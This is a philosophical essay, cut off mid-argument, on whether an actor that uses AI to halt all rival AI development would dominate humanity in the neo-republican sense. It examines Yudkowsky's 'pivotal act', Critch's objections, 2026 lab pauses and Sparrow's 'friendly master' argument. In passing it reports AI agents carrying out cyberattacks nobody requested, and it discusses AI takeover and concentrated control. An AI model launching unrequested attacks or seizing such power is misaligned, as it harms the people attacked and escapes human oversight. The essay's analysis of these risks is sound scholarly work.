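# Republican freedom and benevolent unchecked power over AI development

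## The actor that could stop all rival AI development

Neo-republicanism is a school of political philosophy about what it takes for people to be free. It is named after the Roman republic, not the American party. Neo-republicans, of whom the philosopher Philip Pettit is the best known, hold that a person lacks freedom when someone else could interfere with their choices at will, even if that never happens. They call this condition domination. Their standard is stricter than the common view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. For example, neo-republicans consider a slave unfree even if a kind master goes years without giving an order or striking a blow, because the master could still do either at any time.

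The kind master may have a counterpart in debates about artificial intelligence. Some people who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe have proposed that one actor should safely build a powerful AI system and use it to stop every other AI project. Suppose this worked, and the people behind it used their position only for good. Humanity might owe them its survival, but from then on they could stop its AI work at will, and perhaps much else. Would that be domination, and if so, could preventing a catastrophe justify it?

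### The pivotal act and the quarrel about it

The proposal is called a "pivotal act", though the term covers more than stopping rivals. According to *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), researchers were using the term by late 2021 for good events that "upset the current gameboard". Such events settle the matter in humanity's favour or make that outcome far more likely. The disputed version is forcibly ending everyone else's projects.

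In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument for an actor that could stop all rival AI development. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of alignment research. His essay lists many reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work) will kill everyone.

Yudkowsky argues that the leading AI developer would have limited time to act. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, followed by weaker and weaker ones. An agreement among all the big developers to hold back would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. A careful developer can't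 solve the problem by building something modest either. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, somebody must use it to do a single very large thing that keeps everyone else from building a lethal one.

Yudkowsky argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, because any system strong enough to prevent every other AGI is too strong to be safe through weakness alone. He also thinks that abilities generalize, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He makes both points about the danger of the system itself, but they also apply to the people in charge of it. An actor whose system could stop every AI project on Earth could probably use it for other things too.

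Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had by 2022 met at least a dozen people who meant such proposals in earnest, and more who joked about them in a way that left their meaning unclear. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, broke their reasoning into three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction.
2. If the first group to build it safely allows other projects to carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI.
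3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' means of carrying on.

Critch accepts the first step. He accepts the second if "the group allows" is changed to "the world allows", and much of his objection rests on that change. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first. It can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. The third step follows only if we assume that the company has to do all the work and make all the judgement calls itself.

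Critch also thinks the intention does damage long before anyone acts on it. A laboratory that plans to shut down its competitors by force must hire people who can live with a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and outside institutions will not want to work with such people. Staff start to suspect one another of losing commitment to the plan, and if the team ever obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can act. News of the plan spreads as people change jobs. Competitors then have reason to fear for their property and physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. Critch would like humanity to have some emergency means of shutting down an out-of-control AI, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build it.

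In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch distinguished the outcome from the act. Several states and companies could each bring about part of the change, so that none of them changes the whole world at once. He considers this safer and easier than a solo attempt, though he does not predict that it will succeed. His example of an outcome was a worldwide defence that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked how the people running this defence would watch every computer in the world and what they would do to countries that refused. He also asked, "are we quite sure this world dictatorship stays friendly to its citizens?"

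The disagreement depends largely on probabilities that neither Critch nor Yudkowsky has worked out. Critch lists the drawbacks of acting unilaterally but does not estimate how often a process involving many parties would succeed. Sceptics pointed out at the time that governments had seen frightening demonstrations of research that makes viruses more dangerous, and had plenty of regulatory ideas, but had still not agreed on a ban. Yudkowsky asserts his figures of two years and five actors without deriving them, and his case for haste depends on figures of roughly that size. No estimate of the odds would answer his question about the friendly dictatorship. Even if many parties share the work, somebody will control the finished apparatus. The question applies with more force to Yudkowsky's own proposal, in which a single actor would control the whole apparatus from the first day.

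### The halting actor

Critch worries mostly about the fear, the racing, and the rash use of a new weapon on the way to this power. To find out whether anything is wrong with the power itself, it helps to suppose that none of these things happened.

Suppose a halting actor, which may be a company, a state or a coalition, can detect and stop any rival AI project anywhere. It gained this position through one decisive act, when it ended all other developers' work on a single day without any deaths. Since then, it has otherwise left everyone alone. It doesn't levy taxes, close newspapers or tell people whom to marry. The people who run it mean well and have sound judgment, and the catastrophe they feared does not happen.

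The developers who lost their projects have an ordinary grievance, because someone took away an option they had, and that is a loss of freedom under almost any theory. A schoolteacher in Lagos who never meant to train an AI system lost nothing that day that she would notice. The actor has done nothing to her and, unlike a tyrant, does not wish her harm, so if she has a complaint, it must be about the power the actor holds.

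The actor also has to keep the power to stop rival AI development after using it once. If it gave up that power right away, other people would start again, and by Yudkowsky's estimate the danger would return within a few years.

All this is generous to the actor. A real one would have accidents, factions and successors, and some of the successors would be worse people. Leaving them out has a purpose: a complaint that holds against the kindest version of the actor will hold against the others too, while a complaint that needs a villain is a complaint about villains. The case is also extreme in another way. A commenter under Critch's first post described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which someone with unlimited technical ability needs nobody's agreement, and Critch welcomed the framing. The halting actor sits close to that end of the scale, at least at the moment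 of the decisive act. What happens afterwards can vary, and four versions of the actor mark out the main possibilities:

- The discretionary actor has promised nothing.
- The promising actor has adopted rules for the use of its power, and can change them.
- The locked-in actor has tied itself to a mechanism that it can no longer alter.
- The checked actor needs the consent of others whom it does not control.

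All four could behave identically for a century, and the schoolteacher might never learn from their conduct alone which one she lived under. If she has a complaint against one but not another, the reason must lie in what each could do, or in who could prevent it.

### How far the world is from this case

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any company or state has the power to stop all rival AI development. In the pauses of 2026, companies slowed or stopped only their own work.

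In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for an international effort at restraint in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI development should slow down, he wrote, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators should work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries should coordinate with government support, and that democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing does not mean halting. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest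 laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that the leading companies could in theory slow their own models at any time, but that competition at home and with China discourages this, so the proposals depend on collaboration and to some extent on regulation. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, and would from then on wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing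 Too Fast* (2026). Smaller research runs continued in the meantime, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Neither pause stopped anybody else's work. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It therefore knows far less than the halting actor, which can see every project in the world.

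The heads of these companies do not ask for this power either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants legislation instead. UA.News reported that, under his outline, a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Such a regulator would have some of the power needed to stop all rival development, but only within one country and under a law that a legislature could amend. International arrangements are more limited. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards an incident hotline with China, which would fall far short of a joint power to stop any developer.

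OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, list competition among the things that help prevent a concentration of power. According to the Free Press Journal, Altman had warned in September that AI progress could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to AI, or if power became concentrated in a single person or company. A pivotal act would try to avoid the first danger by bringing about the second. A company that hoped to be the only one with such power would also have good reason to make these statements, so they are weak evidence about anyone's plans. They do show that the people closest to such power think they must publicly disavow concentrating it.

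One feature of the imagined case already exists on a small scale. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work counts as ready, and therefore when the pause ends. It adds that no outsider can audit the calendar. That may be too strong, since Amodei reports that embedded evaluators have begun work with the company, and under his plan they would verify commitments and report incidents. But they could not enforce those commitments, so if Anthropic changed its mind, they could tell the public but not make the pause continue.

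The actor that makes the promise has roughly this relationship to everyone else, except that Anthropic's rule restrains only Anthropic's power over its own models. Suppose an actor that could stop everyone's AI development adopted the same kind of rule and kept it for as long as anyone lives. Suppose also that the world does not end, and the schoolteacher in Lagos lives to old age. Could she still object to power that its holders use well, and if so, on what grounds?

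## Interference and domination

The schoolteacher in Lagos can complain only about what the actor could do, not about anything it has done. Neo-republicans distinguish interference, which is the act, from domination, which is the power to interfere at will. They disagree with other philosophers of freedom mainly over whether the term "domination" is needed at all.

### What the two words mean

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts from a single choice, in which a person has several options and it is up to her which of them comes about. Someone else interferes with her choice by knowingly removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. They can remove an option by stopping her with force, or by keeping it off an agenda they set. Penalties replace options. For example, a fine for speaking at a meeting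 replaces the option of speaking with the option of speaking and paying. Misrepresentation covers lies and manipulation.

The halting actor could have used any of these methods in its decisive act. It could have disabled its rivals' computers, fined any company that carried on, fed researchers false results until they gave up, or just made it known that it was ready to do any of these things. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) treats an offer that people can refuse as only adding an option, but an offer that nobody can refuse as taking the old option away, however welcome the offer is. So an actor that gave medicine to anyone who asked would not be interfering, but one that put the medicine in the water supply would be.

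Pettit gave his classic definition of domination in his 1997 book *Republicanism*. One agent dominates another if three things are true:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. Its power to do so is arbitrary.
3. That power covers at least some of the choices open to the other.

In 2026, Pettit defined domination more briefly as subjection to another agent's power to interfere at will, or more or less at will. "Arbitrary" here describes the power, not how its holder uses it. A power is arbitrary if it is unchecked in the relevant way (neo-republicans disagree about which checks count), even if its holder only ever uses it wisely. Pettit warns that people who miss this distinction mistake his definition for a moral judgement.

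Pettit's own example is an employer who can fire people for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time. The employees can speak as they wish only because the employer is willing, so for Pettit they have latitude rather than liberty.

The employees don't have to know about any of this. Someone may learn years later that another person could have interfered with their most important choices, and conclude that they had been less free than they thought. The dominating agent does have to know about its power, because nobody can do at will what they don't know they can do. So if a company builds an AI system that could shut down its competitors, its domination of them may begin when its own tests reveal that the system can do so.

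Domination also comes in degrees. Pettit writes that it varies with how long the power lasts (a mugger has it for a minute), the kinds of interference it allows, and how difficult and dangerous it is to use. By all these measures, the halting actor has a high degree of domination, at least over AI projects, because its power has no end date, it can find any project in the world, and it has nothing to fear from the people it stops.

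The idea is older than Pettit's work. The Romans used *dominatio* for a master's relation to his slave, and the historian Quentin Skinner did much to revive this way of thinking about freedom. According to the political philosopher Lars Moen, Skinner began to develop his "neo-Roman" theory in the early 1980s and presented it as a challenge to a "liberal hegemony" in political thought. Pettit says that Skinner's history of modern political thought and his articles on Machiavelli influenced him from the beginning. The two mean the same thing, though Pettit speaks of domination and Skinner prefers to speak of dependence on someone's goodwill.

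### Where they come apart

Pettit develops his view from two older ones. Thomas Hobbes thought that an obstacle made people unfree only if it blocked the option they preferred. Isaiah Berlin objected that prisoners could then free themselves by learning to like prison. He compared options to doors and thought that freedom required all of them to be open, including those a person has no wish to go through. Pettit adds that if a doorkeeper can shut any of the doors at his own discretion, a person who walks through an open one does so only with the doorkeeper's permission.

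The kindly slave master is the standard example. Frank Lovett, another leading neo-republican, points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* that if freedom were simply the absence of interference, a kindly master's slaves would be freer than a brutal master's. By the same definition, a slave who learned to please his master would become freer over time. Lovett agrees that these slaves are better off, but doubts that many people would call them more free.

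His other example is closer to the halting actor. An imperial power rules a colony without giving its people any political rights, but takes little interest in it and seldom interferes. The colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws and interferes more than the empire did. Yet most people would say that the nation has gained its liberty. Joseph Priestley made a similar argument about the lightly governed American colonies in 1769, when he wrote that the power that could make the colonists pay one penny could make them pay their last.

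Interference without domination is less familiar. In an example of Pettit's that Lovett retells, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If she pleads one evening and he refuses, he interferes with her choice that night but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the key back the next day. He would dominate her if he could keep the key for good, or if he had taken it uninvited because he was worried about her drinking.

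With two plainer cases, these examples fill a table:

| | Domination | No domination |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | A brutal master whips his slaves | Bob refuses to give Andrea her key, on her instructions |
| No interference | A kindly master leaves his slaves alone | Two neighbours leave each other alone, and the courts would stop either of them from doing otherwise |

The halting actor's position in this table changes over time. While it is an ordinary company that could not stop its competitors, it neither interferes with them nor dominates them, like the neighbours. Once its staff know that they could shut the competitors down, it dominates them as the kindly master dominates his slaves, even though nobody outside has noticed a change. When it carries out the decisive act, it starts to interfere as well, and it keeps interfering for as long as other developers have to allow for being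 stopped again. It then treats the developers as Bob would treat his friend if he had taken the key without being asked. The actor's motives do not affect its position at any stage.

The actor has not interfered with the schoolteacher, even though nobody may now train an AI system. She never had the chips or the money to train one, and Pettit holds that someone who couldn't have taken an option anyway isn't a candidate for freedom in that choice. He would reject the argument that she lost nothing because she never wanted to train one. If the actor's power extends to choices that she can make, it dominates her without interfering, as the kindly master dominates his slaves.

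### Is domination only a risk of interference?

In its simplest form, the sceptic's objection is that non-domination is just another name for secure non-interference, which means a low probability that anyone will interfere. On this view, the kindly master's slaves are unfree because somebody will probably whip them sooner or later, since masters change their minds, die and go bankrupt. Lovett traces the objection to William Paley in 1785 and names Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer among its modern defenders.

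Moen (2020) explains in *The Republican Dilemma* that Carter and Kramer accept that non-interference and non-domination are different concepts. But they deny that the difference affects any judgement about how free someone is, or about which institutions would make people freer.

Carter and Kramer would ask what Pettit's doorkeeper would do if someone walked towards the door. If he would lock it, he already makes that person unfree to leave, whether or not she ever tries. The same goes for threats. They measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to her, and allow for the probability that somebody will prevent them. An employee whose boss would fire her for speaking out is free to speak and free to keep her job, but she probably can't do both, so her overall freedom is smaller. A master who would punish disobedience rules out many combinations in this way, even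 if he never has to punish anyone. As the philosopher Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer accept that the slave's unfreedom then depends on probability and does not follow from the mere fact that he has a master.

Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, points out that the two sides might agree in their judgements for different reasons. Domination may be nothing more than interference, or it may be something separate that tends to occur alongside it. If it is separate, one could occur without the other in a sufficiently unusual case, and the halting actor is an extremely unusual case.

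The goodwill of the people in charge would have to be unusually stable to last for decades. Suppose it has a 5% chance of lapsing in any given year, because they change their minds or someone worse replaces them. The chance of a lapse within 30 years is then 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, and a lapse becomes more likely than not by the fourteenth year. The 5% is invented, but a much lower figure only delays the problem. At 1% a year, the chance of a lapse is 26% over 30 years and 63% over a century.

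Republicans and people who care only about probable interference therefore both have ample reason to want a check on such a power. To keep the risk below 1% over 30 years, the chance of a lapse would have to stay below about one in 3,000 each year. The two sides start to disagree about what to do only when goodwill is that reliable. Checks bring inspections, delays and rules, and Moen explains that theorists like Carter and Kramer would restrict liberty only to gain more liberty overall. If the actor were almost certain to behave well forever, a check might take away more freedom than it protected, but a republican would still have reason to want it.

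### The republican replies

Pettit answers, and Lovett repeats in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that republicans care how interference is made unlikely. A master's exceptional kindness can make it unlikely, but he still has power over the people under him. Republicans want to make rulers less powerful, or their subjects less dependent on them, whereas writers of advice books for princes tried for centuries to make rulers into better people. By this standard, a company that hired only people of excellent character to run its halting system would have improved itself without giving anyone else more freedom.

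This clarifies what republicans want, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Carter and Kramer can agree that the slave still has a master, and ask what freedom he has lost if the master will never interfere. So Pettit also argues that their view has an absurd consequence, which he calls "liberation by ingratiation". If freedom were only a low probability of interference, slaves could gain it by flattering their masters.

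Moen thinks this argument fails, and he seems to be right. He borrows an example from Kramer, in which a bully called Barry won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest humiliates himself. Ernest gives in and gets the apple, but he is no freer than before, because he could always have had it on those terms and still can't have it without the humiliation. Carter and Kramer can therefore agree with Pettit that slaves gain no freedom by learning to please.

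But Barry wants something from Ernest. Moen admits that the case is different if a master lets his slave do anything at all, whether or not the slave grovels. The law of slavery would still stop such a slave from voting or making contracts without his master's approval. Beyond that, a theorist like Carter or Kramer might find little missing from his freedom, and might even judge him freer than some very poor citizens. The halting actor is an even purer case, because it can have all of its power without any law giving the schoolteacher a lower status.

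Republicans can say that she is still unfree only if freedom depends on more than what is likely to happen. They call this the robustness requirement. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (Bryan 2021) quotes Pettit's formulation, in which interference must be absent "over a range of scenarios" where people want different things from what they want now. The most important scenarios are those in which the powerful change their minds. Suppose the people who run the halting actor came to dislike schoolteachers. If they could then do as they liked to her, she is unfree today, however unlikely that change is.

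Critics object that nobody could be free by such a standard, since almost anyone could attack a neighbour tomorrow. Kramer writes that people can strictly rule out domination only in a "utopian fantasy". Pettit replies that he worries about every possible use of a power someone already has, but worries about a power they might acquire only if they are reasonably likely to acquire it. He also asks institutions to punish interference enough that people can't expect to get away with it, not to make it impossible, and he admits that he can't say in general how reliable the punishment must be. This response works well for neighbours, who live under the same police and courts, but it fails for the halting actor if no court or police force can punish it.

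Moen believes that this leaves republicans with a dilemma, which he developed further in a 2024 book of the same title. Pettit asks for enough protection that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. According to Moen, institutions that provide this much also maximise freedom from interference, so the republican ideal adds nothing. Republicans could instead demand protection even against very unlikely interference. This would make their ideal distinctive, but people would have fewer options, and the state would have to mould citizens into vigilant guardians of their institutions. Moen thinks this doesn't suit a modern society whose members want to live in many different ways. In *Introduction*, which opens a symposium on the book, Cass (2025) argues that republicans can resist the charge that their ideal adds nothing.

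The burdens that Moen describes are heavy because ordinary societies contain millions of people who might conceivably interfere with someone, and guarding against all of them means watching everybody. The halting actor is a single agent, so guarding against it could burden everyone else much less, though a check that slowed it down might also allow a dangerous project to proceed.

Boccacci (2023) argues in *Domination and Freedom* that domination reduces the value of people's freedom but not its quantity, which is a compromise between the two sides. On this view, the schoolteacher could have as many options as before and still have a complaint, because options she has only with someone else's permission are worth less to her.

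### The general with the missiles

The philosopher Gerald Gaus thought that the robustness requirement had ridiculous results. He imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s because he enjoyed maintaining them. The general never meant to fire them, and Gaus had never heard of him. Gaus granted that he himself had been a little less secure than he thought. But he found it hard to believe that he had also been less free, or that his freedom increased when the general gave up the missiles.

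Some republicans reply that the general dominates nobody, because domination needs a social relationship. Lovett holds that if one person can act without giving any thought to another, the second does not dominate the first. Bryan rejects this reply and accepts that the general dominates people, the conclusion Gaus thought absurd. Only the general's own disposition keeps the missiles in their silos, and anyone who found out about him would have reason to start taking his wishes into account. For Bryan, cases like this help to find gaps in the institutions meant to protect people. The remedy for the general is to keep track of old weapons and enforce the law across borders. Bryan concedes that the more of these protections a society fixes in advance, the less its citizens can decide for themselves.

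Republicans should find the halting actor easier to condemn than the general, because it has used its power publicly and intends to keep it, while he hides his missiles and never uses them. The developers it stopped have to consider the actor whenever they plan their work, so on Lovett's view it dominates them. If the schoolteacher never has any reason to consider the actor, Lovett's view implies that it does not dominate her, while Bryan's implies that it still might. Whether she has a reason depends on which of her choices the actor could interfere with.

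## Which choices the power reaches

A defender of the halting actor can reply that it blocks only one activity, which almost nobody pursues. The schoolteacher in Lagos can still teach, move house and criticise the government. The actor stops her only from training an advanced AI system, which was beyond her means anyway. If the actor's power goes no further than that, saying that the actor dominates humanity seems an exaggeration.

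Republicans have to take this reply seriously, because many powers to interfere don't matter. If every such power counted, a stranger who could take the last seat in a café would dominate the person behind him, and domination would no longer be worth complaining about. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018).

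### Choices and persons

Pettit deals with the problem by distinguishing the domination of a choice from the domination of a person. Anyone who can interfere at will in a choice dominates that choice, and this may always be bad to some extent. They dominate the person only if they can interfere at will in her basic liberties, the choices that matter for a good life in her society. His examples include managing one's own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house, obtaining material resources and making contracts. The list changes with technology and culture, so a Roman's list would have been very different. Free people are equally secure in these choices, and secure enough to look others in the eye, a standard Pettit calls the eyeball test.

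Basic liberties must also be compossible, which means that each person can exercise them while leaving everyone else able to exercise the same liberty and all the other basic ones. Everyone can choose whom to talk to without stopping others from doing so, but owning slaves could never be a basic liberty because it takes away other people's liberties.

Building dangerous AI seems to fail in the same way. If Yudkowsky is right that a single unsafe AGI would kill everyone, one developer's use of this liberty would end everyone else's liberties. A republican can therefore deny that building dangerous AI is a basic liberty without first weighing the developers' interests against other people's survival. The defender is right about the activity itself. An actor whose only power over people was to stop them from building lethal machines would dominate one of their choices but not them as persons.

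This result depends on how dangerous the activity is. Driving kills people too, yet the law allows it as long as drivers follow the rules of the road. Pettit gives no figure for the risk that a basic liberty may impose on others. An AI project with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster might be treated like driving, while one with a one-in-ten chance clearly would not.

Whether an activity is compossible also depends on how broadly someone describes it. "Training a system that may kill everyone" is not compossible, but writing software and publishing mathematics are, and AI projects consist largely of such things. Pettit expects constitutions, statutes and the continuing decisions of judges to draw these lines. After the decisive act, the halting actor may draw them instead. If it can declare at will that a piece of mathematics belongs to a dangerous project, it has power over what mathematicians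 may tell one another. Mathematicians can object to that power even if they agree that nobody should be free to build the dangerous system.

### The power to take a penny

The republican answer to the defender is that the actor's capacity matters, not the use it has announced. Priestley made the same point about taxes in his remark about the colonists' pennies. He didn't need to predict that Parliament would take their last penny, because it already had the power to take it.

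Whether Priestley's argument applies to the halting actor depends on the actor's tools. If it stops AI projects by breaking into computers or cutting off their electricity, it could do the same to a newspaper or a bank just by changing targets. But suppose its only tool is a switch inside AI chips that can only halt very large training runs. It would then have to acquire a different power to close a newspaper, and for Pettit the chance that it might do so is not yet domination. A republican should therefore admit that Priestley's argument fails for the switch. If the actor relies on an AGI, however, its power will probably be broad, since Yudkowsky expects an AGI's abilities to generalize.

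An example from the political scientist Ian Shapiro might help the defender. In the 1950s, Senator Joseph McCarthy had the same power to interfere in the lives of left-wing and right-wing Americans, but the left had far more reason to fear him. It seems natural to conclude that he dominated only the left. By the same reasoning, an actor known to stop only AI developers would dominate only them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the McCarthy example is most damaging to the view that domination is the only political evil. A republican who recognizes other evils can say that the right was also in McCarthy's power, but that the left was worse off because it suffered more fear and interference. Conservatives were safe only while he thought they were on his side. The schoolteacher would be in a similar position if the actor's tools worked as well on schools as on AI laboratories.

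### Developers, and everyone within reach of enforcement

The actor has the most power over AI developers. The actor can close their projects, and if it also decides what counts as a project, it can decide what they publish, whom they work with and which contracts they sign. The freedoms to make these choices are on Pettit's list of basic liberties. The small number of developers doesn't help the defender, since republicans want these liberties to be secure for every citizen. Pettit quotes Cicero: "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all".

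Enforcement affects many more people. To find every hidden project, the actor also has to search places where there isn't one. It needs to know who is buying chips and what is running on rented computers, and it needs a way to stop what it finds. The schoolteacher's files may sit in the same data centre as a suspect's. Reading them is not interference in Pettit's sense, because she still has all the options she had before. But if the actor can also lock her account or shut down her computer, it can interfere with what she writes and to whom, and it knows from reading her files when to do so.

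Pettit describes three powers that would let a state dominate its citizens, and an enforcer could have all of them:

- Corralling power is the power to keep people inside a jurisdiction. Citizens can sometimes leave a state, but nobody can move away from an actor that can stop a project anywhere on Earth.
- Discriminatory power is the power to treat like cases differently. The actor might raid one university's laboratory and overlook another that does the same work.
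- Discretionary power is the power to choose the rules that apply to everyone. The actor might lower the permitted size of an AI system whenever it liked.

The defender would probably compare the actor to a lifeguard. In one of Pettit's examples, a local council hires lifeguards with plans ready for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer carried out to sea by a current. Their job gives them no general power over beachgoers, but they would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. The actor is like the council's lifeguards only if someone else has settled what counts as an emergency and what the actor may do in response.

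Its reach would also have to grow if, as Yudkowsky expects, weaker and weaker developers become able to build a lethal system. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of chips needed halves every year. A project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. At first the actor could watch only very large data centres, but a decade later it would also have to watch ordinary office buildings. It would then have power over far more people, even though its job had stayed the same.

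### The only supplier left

If the actor keeps developing AI after stopping its rivals, anyone who wants the most advanced systems has to get them from the actor. How much the actor can dominate these people depends partly on how easily they could do without it. In his early work, Lovett argued that one person dominates another only if the other cannot easily leave the relationship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employee who could easily find an equally good job has low "exit costs" and probably depends too little on her boss for him to dominate her. She would depend on him more if her exit costs were higher.

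Lazar (2021), in *Micro-domination*, defines domination partly by how hard it is to leave. His example is a wife who has stayed at home for years. As her skills lose their value to employers, divorce becomes harder for her, and her husband dominates her more even if his behaviour never changes. The same could happen to a school that plans its lessons with AI and stops training teachers to plan them without it. A school that dislikes its AI supplier can switch to a competitor today, but after the decisive act its only way to leave would be to give up the most advanced AI.

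Refusing to serve someone is often merely declining to help her, as the defender may object, but this supplier has also removed the alternatives. A better objection is that people might not need what it supplies. Lazar discusses the philosopher Christopher McCammon's example of a man who owns the only swimming pool for a hundred miles and whose neighbours try to stay in his favour. Few people would call this a serious injustice. Lazar also cites Tom O'Shea, who thinks that the power to deny people something is domination if they need it, but not if they merely want it. By that standard, advanced AI might start out like the swimming pool, but it would become a need once people couldn't get medical care, open a bank account or keep a job without it.

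In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that technology companies already dominate their users, and that being able to leave a platform doesn't set them free. First, leaving can have "extreme costs". Google, for example, collects data through email and document storage, so avoiding advertisements based on that data would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, even at work. Second, platforms influence the users who remain, and those users help choose the politicians and laws that also govern people who have left.

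Most of Hamilton's cases involve social media and advertising, and he gives examples of what people lose by leaving but doesn't measure these losses. He accepts that recent research dispels some fears about what the companies' algorithms do to people, but argues that the companies' power is objectionable even if they don't use it. In one case involving an AI company, a man used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI ended the bid by blocking his access. Hamilton grants that this may seem reasonable, but points out that a company had removed a potential candidate from the ballot. If OpenAI had been the only supplier, the man would have had no other company to try.

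Some people would depend on the supplier without ever using its systems. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the developers of AI for healthcare and public administration have uncontrolled power over indirect users and society at large, as well as over the people who operate the systems. Her reasons are that developers make the important decisions, the systems are so opaque that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for them, and social structures make it difficult for the people affected to challenge the results. A patient can't avoid this power by refusing to use AI if her hospital uses it anyway.

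### Many small powers

Much of what a sole supplier could do to the schoolteacher would be trivial. The supplier could change how its system marks essays, make her wait longer for answers, or stop the system from discussing some topic with her pupils. None of these powers would give her much reason for fear or deference, so each would pass the eyeball test.

Lazar argues that tests like this can miss micro-domination, in which someone has power over many choices that matter little one by one but a great deal together. O'Shea coined the term while writing about disability. His example is a patient in a psychiatric ward, where the staff decide when she can use the phone and whom she can spend time with. Each decision is minor, but together they are stifling. Lazar adds the example of a factory manager who can assign a worker the most repetitive tasks every week. A week of this work does her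 no lasting harm, but a career of it will injure her.

Lazar imagines a committee that checks the nurses' powers one at a time. It might approve their power to decide when a patient eats, then when she goes to bed, and so on, without noticing how little she decides for herself. He concedes that Pettit could agree that the whole set of powers fails the eyeball test, so he objects to how people would apply the test rather than to the test itself. He suggests examining whole relationships instead, but points out that usually nobody can predict how long someone will spend in a hospital or a job. The halting actor is an easier case because it has no competitors and its power has no end date, so anyone judging its small powers should assume that people will live under them for the rest of their lives.

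So the defender's reply works only for an actor with very limited abilities. For its power to stay narrow, a halting actor would have to be unable to:

- decide by itself which AI projects are dangerous
- use its means of stopping them against anything else
- single out people for inspection, or use what it learns about them for other purposes
- withdraw or alter AI services that people can't do without, or stop others from supplying systems already known to be safe
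- extend its own reach as the technology changes.

The actor must be unable to do these things, not just unwilling. The final condition also conflicts with the actor's purpose. If dangerous systems need fewer chips every year, an actor whose reach never grows will eventually miss one. Someone else would have to decide whether to extend its reach, and be able to refuse.

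## Whether a good will removes domination

A defender of the halting actor may answer that the difference between being unable and being unwilling stops mattering once the actor is good enough. If the people in charge would never lock the schoolteacher out of her account, and nothing could change their minds, it seems odd to insist that they could lock her out.

Philosophers have debated this question about superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than any human. It is a good test case for the defender because designers might be able to build goodwill into a machine, which nobody can do with a board of directors.

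### Sparrow's case against a friendly master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that once computers took control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligence have since tried to work out how to make it friendly, so that it keeps caring about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would not make Minsky's future any more attractive, because a pet is still under its owner's power even when the owner is kind.

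Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, disagrees with Sparrow but sets out his argument clearly. Slightly condensed, it goes like this:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. So we should not want anything to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
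5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few people would reject the first premise, and the next two steps follow from Pettit's definitions of freedom and domination. The fourth premise needs a defence because, although a superintelligence could obviously interfere, its friendliness might prevent its power from being arbitrary. Sparrow considers several ways this might work.

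The AI might interfere with people only when this benefits them. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

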